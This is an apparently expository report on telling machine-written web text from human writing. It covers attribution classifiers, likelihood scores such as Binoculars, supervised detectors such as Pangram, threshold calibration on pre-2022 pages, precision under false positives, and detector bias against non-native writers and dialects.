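A classifier can identify which model wrote a text when the candidates are known. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a neural classifier identified which of five chatbots had written an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises further tests from that study. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the words were shuffled, so word order added fairly little. Markdown alone (the symbols that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists) gave 73.1%, but text extraction may remove much of that formatting before a curator sees the page.

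New versions of a model reduce attribution accuracy more than new genres do. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system called ATLAS on passages of about 90 to 220 words from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). For each family they adapted a language model to predict that family's writing, and ATLAS picks the family whose adapted model predicts a passage best. Its accuracy was 99.7% on familiar genres and versions, 98.0% on new genres with a new persona instruction, and 84.3% on newer versions from the same families. When genre and version both changed, accuracy fell to 74.3%, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier method. Attribution also doesn't always carry over from one language to another, according to research cited in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026).

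A curator can also ask a chatbot who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked leading chatbots who had written them, without giving any candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight. It rarely named the exact model. Of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, it named the exact model for one. For the rest, it usually named an older model from the same company.

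That last failure makes it harder to check dates. Nobody can publish a model's output before the model exists, so knowing the exact version would give the earliest possible date for a page. Knowing only the company is much less useful, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all had chatbots since 2023.

The chatbots also explained their answers, associating GPT with hedged claims and short aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented quotations. They cited punctuation too, such as GPT's curly quotation marks and the spaces around Claude's dashes. Punctuation can mislead a curator, because publishing software often converts straight quotation marks to curly ones and house style may dictate the dashes.

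Distillation, which trains a model on the output of another model (its teacher), can pass on the teacher's style. ATLAS attributed most of the texts from each of six distilled models to the right teacher. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of distilling Claude. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three best chatbots attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

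Ko and colleagues found that ATLAS attributed 85% of the earlier Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, but its only options in that test were GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could not attribute them to Moonshot. In the other study, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of the model's texts to Moonshot. Even without a fixed list of options, a text attributed to Claude may come from either Claude or a model that learned to write like it.

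## Likelihood scores and trained detectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Besides counting words and commas, a curator can therefore use a model to measure how predictable each word in a text is, given the words before it. Models usually assign higher probabilities to the words in another model's text than to the words in human writing. Some detectors compute a score directly from these probabilities and need no training examples. Others, called supervised detectors, are language models trained on many texts labelled human or synthetic.

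### The capybara problem

The usual measure of predictability is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) Σ ln *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token with a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Developers train language models to make this score small, and chatbots mostly choose likely tokens, so their text tends to score low.

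A threshold on log-perplexity alone works badly, because the score depends on the subject as well as the author. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very unlikely pair unless the reader has seen the prompt, and the open model Falcon, scoring the answer without it, gave a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. Web pages don't come with their prompts, so a curator would have the same trouble with synthetic pages on odd subjects.

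### The Binoculars score

Hans and colleagues' solution, Binoculars, compares the surprise in a text with the surprise one should expect at each point. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions:

1. Calculate the text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct.
2. At each position, take the probabilities that Falcon-7B gives to all possible next tokens. Calculate how improbable a token drawn from them would be, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The average over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity.
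3. Divide the log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity.
4. Flag the text if the result is below a threshold, which was 0.901 in the paper.

If *p* stands for Falcon-7B's probabilities and *q* for those of Falcon-7B-Instruct, the score is

*B* = Σᵢ ln *q*(*xᵢ*) / Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*)

where *v* runs over every token that could have come at position *i*. A strange subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes much less than the log-perplexity does. If someone drew every token at random from Falcon-7B's probabilities, the text would score about 1. Human writing also averages about 1. Chatbots favour likely tokens more strongly than a random draw would, so their text scores lower.

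In this invented example, a person writes ten words of a recipe and a chatbot writes ten words about the capybara. To keep the sums short, we assume that the two models make identical predictions and that only a few words are possible at each position.

| | Probabilities of the possible words | Times the writer chose each | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
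| Human recipe | 80%, 20% | 7, 3 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Synthetic capybara story | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 1.07 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

The recipe's log-perplexity is (7 × 0.22 + 3 × 1.61)/10 = 0.64, and its expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. On log-perplexity alone, the recipe looks more machine-like than the story because recipes are easier to predict. Dividing log-perplexity by expected surprise reverses the order, and the 0.901 threshold classifies both correctly. The real capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0.

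Binoculars did very well on the chatbots of its time. Without being trained on ChatGPT's output, it caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Its worst mistakes are on famous texts. The US Constitution scored 0.76 because models have memorised it, and Binoculars classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They note that this is a drawback for anyone removing synthetic text from a training corpus. A curator would lose some of the best-known human writing on the web. Random strings of tokens average about 1.35, so gibberish passes as human and needs a separate filter.

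DetectGPT had another model rewrite parts of a text many times, then checked whether the original was more probable than the rewrites. Its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, skips the rewriting and calculates the expected surprise directly from the probabilities, much as Binoculars does. It then subtracts the actual surprise instead of dividing, and expresses the difference in standard deviations, so higher scores are more machine-like. The capybara story in the example would score about 1.5 and the recipe about −0.8. In He and Govindan's tests on web pages, which mostly used older models, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.984 and 0.983.

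### Training on mirrored texts

A supervised detector also starts from a language model, but the developer replaces its last step, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a label. Like a style classifier, the detector may learn the length, topic or formatting of its training texts instead of their authorship.

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, explain how their company, Pangram, tries to keep its classifier from relying on differences in topic or length. For every human text, a chatbot writes a "mirror" that matches it in both. For a 120-word, four-star restaurant review, the prompt asks for a four-star review of the same restaurant in about 120 words. For an essay, the chatbot suggests a title and then writes an essay of the same length under it. Some prompts include the original's opening sentences, which pushes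 the chatbot towards its style. Pangram also removes giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", so the two texts differ mostly in wording.

Mirrors alone did not make the detector accurate enough. Pangram had about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier, but adding randomly chosen pairs stopped helping at around 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and accuracy never got above 98%. Most pairs were so easy to tell apart that the detector learned nothing more from them. Emi and Spero therefore went looking for "hard negatives", human texts that the detector mistakes for synthetic ones:

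1. Train a detector on randomly chosen pairs.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect a sample of those it wrongly flags.
3. Generate a mirror for each of them.
4. Add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set, and train again.
5. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

Without the mirrors in step 4, the developer would add only the wrongly flagged human texts, and the detector might learn to pass everything that resembles them, including synthetic text.

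On held-out human texts, mining cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia, the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. Emi and Spero had kept email out of the training data, and the rate still fell there, from 6.6% to either 0.8% or zero (their report gives both figures). This suggests that the detector did more than memorise its hard cases.

A remaining weakness of trained detectors is that they learn mostly from older human writing, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote any given text published after 2022. People have since picked up some of the words that chatbots use often, and the training data contains few examples of how people write now.

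### Scoring how much a model has edited

ChatGPT revised the English in the column signed Ervin B. Hoskins, so neither "human" nor "synthetic" describes it well. Pangram's researchers developed EditLens for such cases. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully synthetic).

The training labels come from comparing each edited text with its human original, a procedure Huang and colleagues also used and described in their study of research papers. A program turns both versions into embeddings and measures the distance between them. A distance below 0.03 gets a label of 0, one above 0.15 gets a label of 1, and labels rise linearly in between, so 0.09 gives 0.5. The detector then learns to estimate the label from the edited text alone, since a curator will not have the original.

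Pangram released two small EditLens models for non-commercial use, the larger of which is generally known as Open Pangram. It scored texts close to human when the writing tool Grammarly had only fixed their mistakes, and further from human when Grammarly had made them more detailed. In Pangram's own test, Open Pangram classified 90% of texts correctly as human, edited or synthetic, compared with 57% for Binoculars, 59% for Fast-DetectGPT and about 33% for guessing. The test favours Open Pangram, which had trained on texts from the same collection, but the size of the gap suggests that likelihood scores are badly suited to edited text.

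Individual words may be part of the explanation. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in model-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. EditLens can learn such words, but none of the 14 style features in the researchers' simple classifier recorded them.

An EditLens score doesn't show where the editing is. A text that a model half rewrote can get the same score as one it revised moderately throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) distinguishes these cases by scoring every word, then reporting how much of the text a model edited and how heavily. The product of those two numbers agrees closely with the EditLens score (a rank correlation of at least 0.91). The word-level scores would be more useful to a curator who wants to cut one synthetic section from a page and keep the rest.

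Researchers also disagree about when an edited text stops counting as human-written. Desai and colleagues counted prose as AI-written if it had passed through a model at all, and in the lightest edits of one dataset the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that part of their comparison rather than mark it wrong for using a different definition. Cut-offs also vary between versions. Shan and colleagues treated Open Pangram scores below 0.16 as human, while *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) set the limit for that commercial version at 0.25. A stored score is of little use without a record of the detector and version that produced it.

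### How accurate is Pangram 4?

Pangram published its best-known figures in July 2026, in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues. The report gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false-negative rate of 0.3396%. The company measured both rates itself. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the test sets contained a million English web samples and 519,993 synthetic texts from 26 models, so the rates represent about 41 wrongly flagged human texts and 1,766 missed synthetic ones.

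The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which cannot come from the same test. A detector that catches 99.66% of synthetic texts at a false-positive rate of 0.0041% must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965, because sensitivity never falls as the threshold loosens. The lower figure presumably comes from harder texts, which suggests that the detector does not reach 99.66% sensitivity on all kinds of text.

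Outside tests support the low false-positive rate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had archived before 2022, and it flagged two. The rate Pangram reports would produce about one false positive in a sample that size, so the results are compatible. The research group Epoch AI tested the earlier version 3.3.2 on 495 human passages and found no false positives, though a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 0.6%.

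The evidence on missed texts is much more mixed. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that three leading models had written from a basic prompt, but missed 10% when the models imitated a particular author. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully synthetic texts across 24 public datasets. Their test was not independent, because Bradley Emi and Jenna Russell co-wrote both that paper and the Pangram 4 report.

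Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on RAID, a large public benchmark, and their figures imply that it missed about 13% of the synthetic texts. Masrour and colleagues had reported that version 3.3 missed 0.93% in a random sample of RAID. A newer version is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two tests may have used different parts of the benchmark, which includes text from chatbots, text from older models not tuned for chat, and copies altered to mislead detectors.

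Pangram 4 did worst on the research papers that Huang and colleagues used. Given text extracted from PDFs, it caught 69% of the prose by five leading models and 32% of the proofs. Pangram had left mathematical prompts out of its own evaluation, so these results don't contradict its report. Much of the shortfall came from a strict threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold until Pangram 4 flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. Their own text detector, trained on such papers, caught 92% and 88% at the same false-positive rate, so the rest of the shortfall probably came from Pangram 4's training data.

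A flag from Pangram 4 is therefore strong evidence that a model was involved, at least for ordinary prose. A pass is weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, and how much weaker depends on the genre. Masrour and colleagues also warn that false positives are more frequent in lists, instructions, technical manuals, templated text and dense equations, all of which are common on the web.

### Detectors and the models of 2026

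Binoculars no longer works on text from the best current models. In mid-2025, He and Govindan built a pipeline around it that combines the scores of 15 pages to classify a whole site. At the time, it missed only about 2% of the sites they had made with Wix's AI website builder. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and the pipeline then identified none of 67 newly built sites. Their median page scored 0.97, close to the human average, whereas pages from the old builder had scored 0.86.

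He and Govindan could not tell which model Wix had switched to, so they tested the pipeline on nine models from 2026 by replacing the main text on the pages of seven sites with each model's writing. The pipeline missed every site written by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed only 0% to 29% of the sites written by each of MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the median scores for the five models it missed every time were all between 0.941 and 0.977, so it did not miss them narrowly.

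Moving the threshold would not have helped much. He and Govindan took 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014, and found that any single Binoculars threshold would misclassify at least 37.5% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Pangram classified all 1,320 correctly. That is impressive, but the synthetic posts all came from one website builder, which may use a single model, and they could be easier to tell from pages written in 2014 than from human pages written in 2026.

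It is not clear why text from the newest models scores like human text. Hans and colleagues suspected that Binoculars worked on so many models because developers built them alike and trained them on similar web text. The two Falcon models date from 2023 and may predict current chatbots' writing poorly. If so, a newer pair of models might make the method effective again. Visokay and colleagues tried one, Qwen2.5-7B, and dropped it after it reached an AUROC of only 0.702 on English text. But their benchmarks consisted largely of older synthetic text, so that result is weak evidence about whether a newer pair could catch GPT-6 Sol.

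Supervised detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar models, though they lose less. Huang and colleagues left each of four leading models out of training in turn and tested on it. The detection rate of the detector that worked from LaTeX code was 11 percentage points lower for proofs and 7 points lower for prose passages than when it had trained on all four. Pangram retrains its detector regularly, and Masrour and colleagues list better detection of Claude 4.7 and recent GPT models among the changes in version 3.3, so the previous version must have missed more text from those models.

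A page's crawl date can help a curator choose a detector. Binoculars is still reasonable for pages that Common Crawl archived in 2023 or 2024, because the models that defeat it did not exist yet. If a page was archived in late 2026, a human-like Binoculars score is almost no evidence that a person wrote it.

### Language, length and cost

Visokay and colleagues compared the two families on the same material before scoring more than five million pages from Common Crawl. For Binoculars and Open Pangram, they chose thresholds that flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. For Pangram 4, they used the detector's own labels and scored fewer pages because it is priced by the word.

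| | Binoculars | Open Pangram | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, synthetic English text (RAID) | 0.727 | 0.720 | about 0.87 |
| Sensitivity, synthetic non-English text | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.708 |
| Share of co-written English texts flagged | 34.1% | 94.2% | not reported |
| Texts per second | 10.6 | 30.1 | not reported |

Open Pangram was no better than Binoculars on fully synthetic English text, even though it had made almost no errors in Pangram's own tests. Those tests used texts from the collection that supplied its training data. When Visokay and colleagues excluded that collection, Open Pangram's measured sensitivity to synthetic English fell from 0.899 to 0.725. A supervised detector can look nearly perfect on a benchmark just because the benchmark and its training data come from the same source, so a curator should check the training data before trusting the score.

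All three did worse outside English. Binoculars depends on how well the Falcon models handle a language, and Hans and colleagues found that it missed much of the synthetic text in all four lower-resource languages they tested, though it seldom flagged human text. Open Pangram's low figure seems to come from the detector itself, since Pangram 4 caught nearly twice as much of the same material. Even 0.708 may overstate performance on current web pages, because the synthetic texts in that benchmark came from 2023 models. The benchmark also left out several major languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese.

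*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations from the text the detector is meant for. Much of the web in smaller languages is machine-translated, so curators working in those languages need to decide for themselves whether a machine-translated human article counts as synthetic.

Open Pangram's clearest advantage is on text that people and models wrote together. In the benchmark's 258 essays and scientific texts, a model had written a median of 77% of the tokens. Binoculars missed about two thirds of these texts, perhaps because the human passages raised the average surprise. Open Pangram is more sensitive, but it also flags old human web pages at a rate far above the 1% that its threshold was meant to allow.

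Short texts are difficult for both families because they contain fewer clues. In one of Hans and colleagues' datasets, Binoculars missed 4% of synthetic texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an evaluation from the University of Chicago, found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages and slightly more on short ones. Pangram lowered its minimum length from 75 words to 50 in version 3.2. On research papers, though, Huang and colleagues found Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages, while their own detectors stayed accurate below 100 words. The difficulty therefore also depends on training.

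Cost may decide which detector to use on a whole corpus. He and Govindan ran Binoculars on rented hardware for about $300 per 100,000 sites, or 20 cents per thousand pages at 15 pages per site. They estimated that Pangram would cost more than 300 times as much. The gap has probably grown, because Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, a two- to tenfold increase according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At that price, checking a thousand of the documents that Desai and colleagues used, which averaged 751 words, would cost $376.

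At those rates, scoring the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool would cost about $2 million with Binoculars and $3.6 billion with Pangram. Page lengths differ and a large customer would surely get a discount, but a curator could still afford Pangram only for samples and doubtful cases, and would have to use something cheaper for the rest.

Open Pangram is the obvious candidate. It processes 30 texts per second, so one copy would need about ten years for the same pool, and a thousand copies would need under four days. Binoculars would take almost three times as long. However, Pangram's licence forbids commercial use of the open model, which rules it out for most companies that train language models.

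Another option is to ask a chatbot. Desai and colleagues gave leading chatbots one document at a time and asked whether a person or a model had written it. In 2024 this worked poorly, and GPT-4o classified only 55% of prose texts correctly. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully synthetic texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per thousand documents, a fourteenth of Pangram's price but more than a hundred times the price of Binoculars.

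The chatbots' explanations help a curator checking flagged pages by hand, and they can expose bad reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. On human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument. Dates seldom changed the verdict overall: replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents made no more difference than asking twice. Still, in a corpus with many wrong dates, removing them before asking would be sensible.

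A curator can also combine the two families because they work so differently. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged the same 5,278, or 0.3%. Visokay and colleagues calculated that 5,422 would overlap by chance, so the two detectors make unrelated mistakes on human text. A page that both flag is therefore much more suspicious than a page that only one flags. Their misses on synthetic text overlap somewhat. On RAID, each catches about 72% of synthetic text alone, and requiring both flags would catch about 58%.

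## Setting a threshold and counting the cost of false positives

Most detectors come with a preset threshold, but its false positive rate on one kind of text is a poor guide to its rate on another. A curator can measure the rate directly by running the detector on text that people must have written. Web pages from before chatbots are the obvious choice because Common Crawl has billions of them and they resemble the pages in the corpus.

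### Calibrating on old web pages

The procedure is simple:

1. Draw a random sample of pages that Common Crawl archived before 2022, from as many sites as possible.
2. Extract and clean their text with the same programs that prepared the corpus.
3. Score every page with the detector.
4. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that only the most machine-like 1% of the old pages pass it.
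5. Check the rate on a second sample of old pages.

Visokay and colleagues showed why a benchmark is a poor substitute. They set Open Pangram and Binoculars to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, then ran both on English-language pages from 30 crawls between January 2019 and December 2021. The table shows how many pages each detector wrongly flagged. Every row except the second covers only English pages.

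| Pages archived before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Bilingual pages made up about a quarter of the sample but produced two thirds of Open Pangram's false positives. Common Crawl's language label covers the whole page, so a German menu or footer can make an English article count as bilingual. The result therefore doesn't mean that the detector is biased against bilingual people.

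A single threshold can't give the same error rate on every kind of page, but a curator could set a separate one for each, so that Open Pangram flags 1% of old bilingual pages and 1% of old English-only ones. Open Pangram would then miss more synthetic text on bilingual pages, because their threshold would be stricter. The curator can't measure this loss of sensitivity on old pages, which contain almost no synthetic text, and so needs a separate set of texts known to be synthetic.

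Confirming a low false positive rate requires a large sample of human texts. If a detector flags none of *n* independent human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 human texts with none flagged.

Pages from one site are not independent. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates. The standard formula for the effective sample size is *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the total number of pages, *m* is the number of pages per site and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two pages of the same site. If a curator samples 100 pages from each of 100 sites and *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000/50.5, or about 198 independent pages. Sampling one page from each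 of 10,000 sites avoids this correlation within sites.

Calibrating this way also assumes that people wrote the old pages. Some early models, such as GPT-3, were producing web text before 2022, so Open Pangram's flags might have been correct. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. On benchmarks, Pangram 4 also flags most of the text that Open Pangram flags correctly, so nearly all of the 1,593 were probably errors.

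People's vocabulary and site templates have changed since 2021, so a false-positive rate measured on old pages may underestimate the rate on human-written pages today. Visokay and colleagues allowed for this change in their statistical model but could not measure it. Measuring it would take recent text that people wrote under observation, which is expensive to collect. One benchmark they used, AITDNA, has 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%.

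### How many flags are right

Precision depends on prevalence (*π*), sensitivity (*s*) and the false-positive rate (*f*):

precision = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The table applies this to one million documents. The 24% prevalence is Visokay and colleagues' estimate for all web pages in August 2026, and the 20% is their estimate for bilingual pages. The 1% is an invented figure for an early crawl.

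| Detector and documents | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, error rate for English-only pages | 24% | 72% | 4.5% | 172,800 | 34,200 | 83.5% |
| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 20% | 72% | 28.5% | 144,000 | 228,000 | 38.7% |
| Open Pangram, early crawl | 1% | 72% | 4.5% | 7,200 | 44,550 | 13.9% |
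| Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag | 24% | 58% | 0.3% | 139,200 | 2,280 | 98.4% |
| Pangram 4 | 24% | 87% | 0.01% | 208,800 | 76 | over 99.9% |

In the first row, humans wrote about one in six of the flagged documents. On bilingual pages, more than half of the same detector's flags are wrong, mostly because its false-positive rate is six times as high. The early crawl contains so little synthetic text that six in seven flags are wrong. Curators should therefore exclude pages from before 2022 from the search.

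In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are mostly machine-written. If a detector caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the other sites, about a sixth of its flags would be wrong.

The sensitivities in the table come from RAID, whose synthetic texts are mostly from 2023 or earlier. Text from newer models is harder to detect, which lowers precision as well as sensitivity. If Open Pangram caught only 36% of the synthetic documents in the first row, its wrong flags would stay at 34,200, but its correct flags would fall to 86,400 and its precision to 71.6%. The fourth row is probably the most optimistic, because Binoculars misses most text from several leading models of 2026.

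Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. He and Govindan cite results on RAID in which lowering Binoculars' false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of synthetic texts it missed from 20% to 27%. For a million documents at 24% prevalence, this works out as follows:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 192,000 | 38,000 | 83.5% |
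| 1% | 175,200 | 7,600 | 95.8% |
| Difference | 16,800 | 30,400 | 35.6% |

The bottom row is the most useful for choosing between the two thresholds. Only 35.6% of the extra documents that the looser threshold flags are synthetic. Its overall precision of 83.5% looks acceptable because most of its correct flags are on documents that the stricter threshold also catches.

Whether those extra flags are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If *C* is the harm from deleting a human document and *B* is the harm from keeping a synthetic one, deletion is worthwhile only when the probability that the document is synthetic exceeds *C*/(*C* + *B*). If the two harms are equal, that is 50%. The looser threshold would be worth using only if keeping a synthetic document did at least 1.8 times as much harm as deleting a human one (30,400/16,800). Curators can rarely measure these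 harms exactly, but even a rough ratio is a better basis for a threshold than a developer's default.

### Templates, copied text and formulaic writing

A false-positive rate is an average, and the rate is much higher for some kinds of human writing. When He and Govindan tested their pipeline on 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014, it classified 20 as mostly machine-written. They inspected those 20, and one was htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. Language models have memorised the Bible, as they have the US Constitution.

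False positives do more harm in a deduplicated corpus, because the flagged page may be the only remaining copy of a much-copied text. Removing it deletes the text from the corpus completely. The curator can easily protect old texts by searching crawls from before 2022 for the same wording and exempting any page that matches, whatever its score.

Another of the 20 was a Hewlett-Packard shopping site, where the extraction program had left disclaimers in the text. Such material repeats across a site, which may be why errors cluster within sites. Before scoring pages, He and Govindan dropped those that were short, consisted mostly of lists or repeated phrases, or largely duplicated others on the same site. With these filters, the pipeline misclassified 0.12% of human-written sites, down from 1.7%.

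Stray text can also change the result for a single document. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks from applicants' essays before the final scoring. This changed the detector's label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A curator who calibrates a threshold on clean text will therefore get a different error rate on messy text.

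Instructions, technical manuals and other formulaic genres are hard to fix by cleaning because their content requires predictable wording. For example, there are few ways to tell someone to switch off the power before opening a printer. A calibration sample should include enough text from each of these genres to measure their error rates separately, particularly if the corpus needs them.

### Non-native writers and dialects

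The best-known evidence of bias is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors classified more than half of the essays as machine-written (recounted in *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025). Liang and colleagues attributed this to low perplexity. A learner with a smaller vocabulary uses common words in common patterns, which a language model predicts easily.

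That result is important historically, but it doesn't give the error rate of a detector in use now. *BAID*, a broader and more recent test, pairs each of more than 200,000 samples of human writing with a synthetic version and covers groups defined by race, age, dialect and other characteristics. Basu and colleagues ran four free detectors at their default thresholds. Desklib, a supervised detector, was generally the most accurate. The table gives the share of human texts that Desklib wrongly flagged, calculated from the share it correctly passed.

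| Human writing | Wrongly flagged by Desklib |
|---|---|
| School essays, students not learning English | 15% |
| School essays, students learning English | 23% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% |
| Short messages, Standard American English | 65% |
| Short messages, African American Vernacular English | 80% |
| Short messages, Singaporean English | 74% |

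The gap between English learners and other students is good evidence of bias because both groups wrote essays for the same collection, but it is much smaller than expected from the 2023 result. Differences by race were also mostly small. Desklib wrongly flagged 14% of essays by white students, 13% by Black students, 18% by Asian and Pacific Islander students, and 35% by American Indian students, though the last group had only 184 samples.

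The dialect results are harder to interpret. Desklib also flagged most of the short messages in Standard American English, so length is probably a large part of the problem. The messages also came from different collections, which may differ in more than dialect. Still, a curator who ran Desklib on social media posts would delete most of the human writing in all three varieties.

The choice of detector mattered even more than the writer's group. E5-small, another of the four detectors, wrongly flagged between 63% and 83% of the school essays, depending on the group. A threshold that produces this many false positives is unfit for filtering a corpus, even if the errors are spread evenly across groups.

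Leading commercial detectors do much better, at least on essays by applicants to a selective university. Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The 2022 application round closed on December 1, one day after ChatGPT was released, so they treated every flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly false positive rates for that period.

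| What counts as a flag | Share of essays flagged | Share of applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. This is strong evidence against a bias as large as that of 2023, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Across all six years, 1,580 applicants submitted language scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, they wrote about 4,000 essays, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce about four wrong flags, too few to tell whether the true rate was double that of native speakers. These applicants also wrote English well enough to apply for a master's degree, unlike many people who write on the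 web.

Including the "mixed" label raised Pangram's error rate more than tenfold. A curator looking for text that people and models wrote together will therefore delete far more human writing than one looking only for fully synthetic text. As the last column shows, the rate per person was several times the rate per essay, because each applicant had several chances to be wrongly flagged.

### What a corpus loses

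The most obvious harm from false positives is the loss of human text. At a false-positive rate of 4.5%, a curator deletes 34,200 of the 760,000 human documents in the first example. The share of words lost would probably be higher, because Open Pangram makes more errors on long pages. Pages of at least 1,800 characters made up 54% of the old English-only sample but received about 71% of the wrong flags. This false-positive rate may hardly matter to a developer with trillions of tokens of English, but it could matter a great deal for a language with little text online.

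Losing rare knowledge could be more serious, though nobody appears to have measured how much of it detectors remove. If thousands of pages explain photosynthesis, deleting 4.5% of them does little harm. But suppose only five pages, all on one site, describe a particular village festival. If errors were independent, the chance of losing all five would be 0.045⁵, or about one in 5.4 million. If the site's template causes the errors and its pages are flagged together, the chance is 4.5%, or about one in 22. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a curator should check how many sites lose most of their pages.

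Filtering can also leave some groups with a smaller share of the corpus. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven earlier filters for quality and offensive content to samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. A widely used list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among the Western women removed by this list and similar filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

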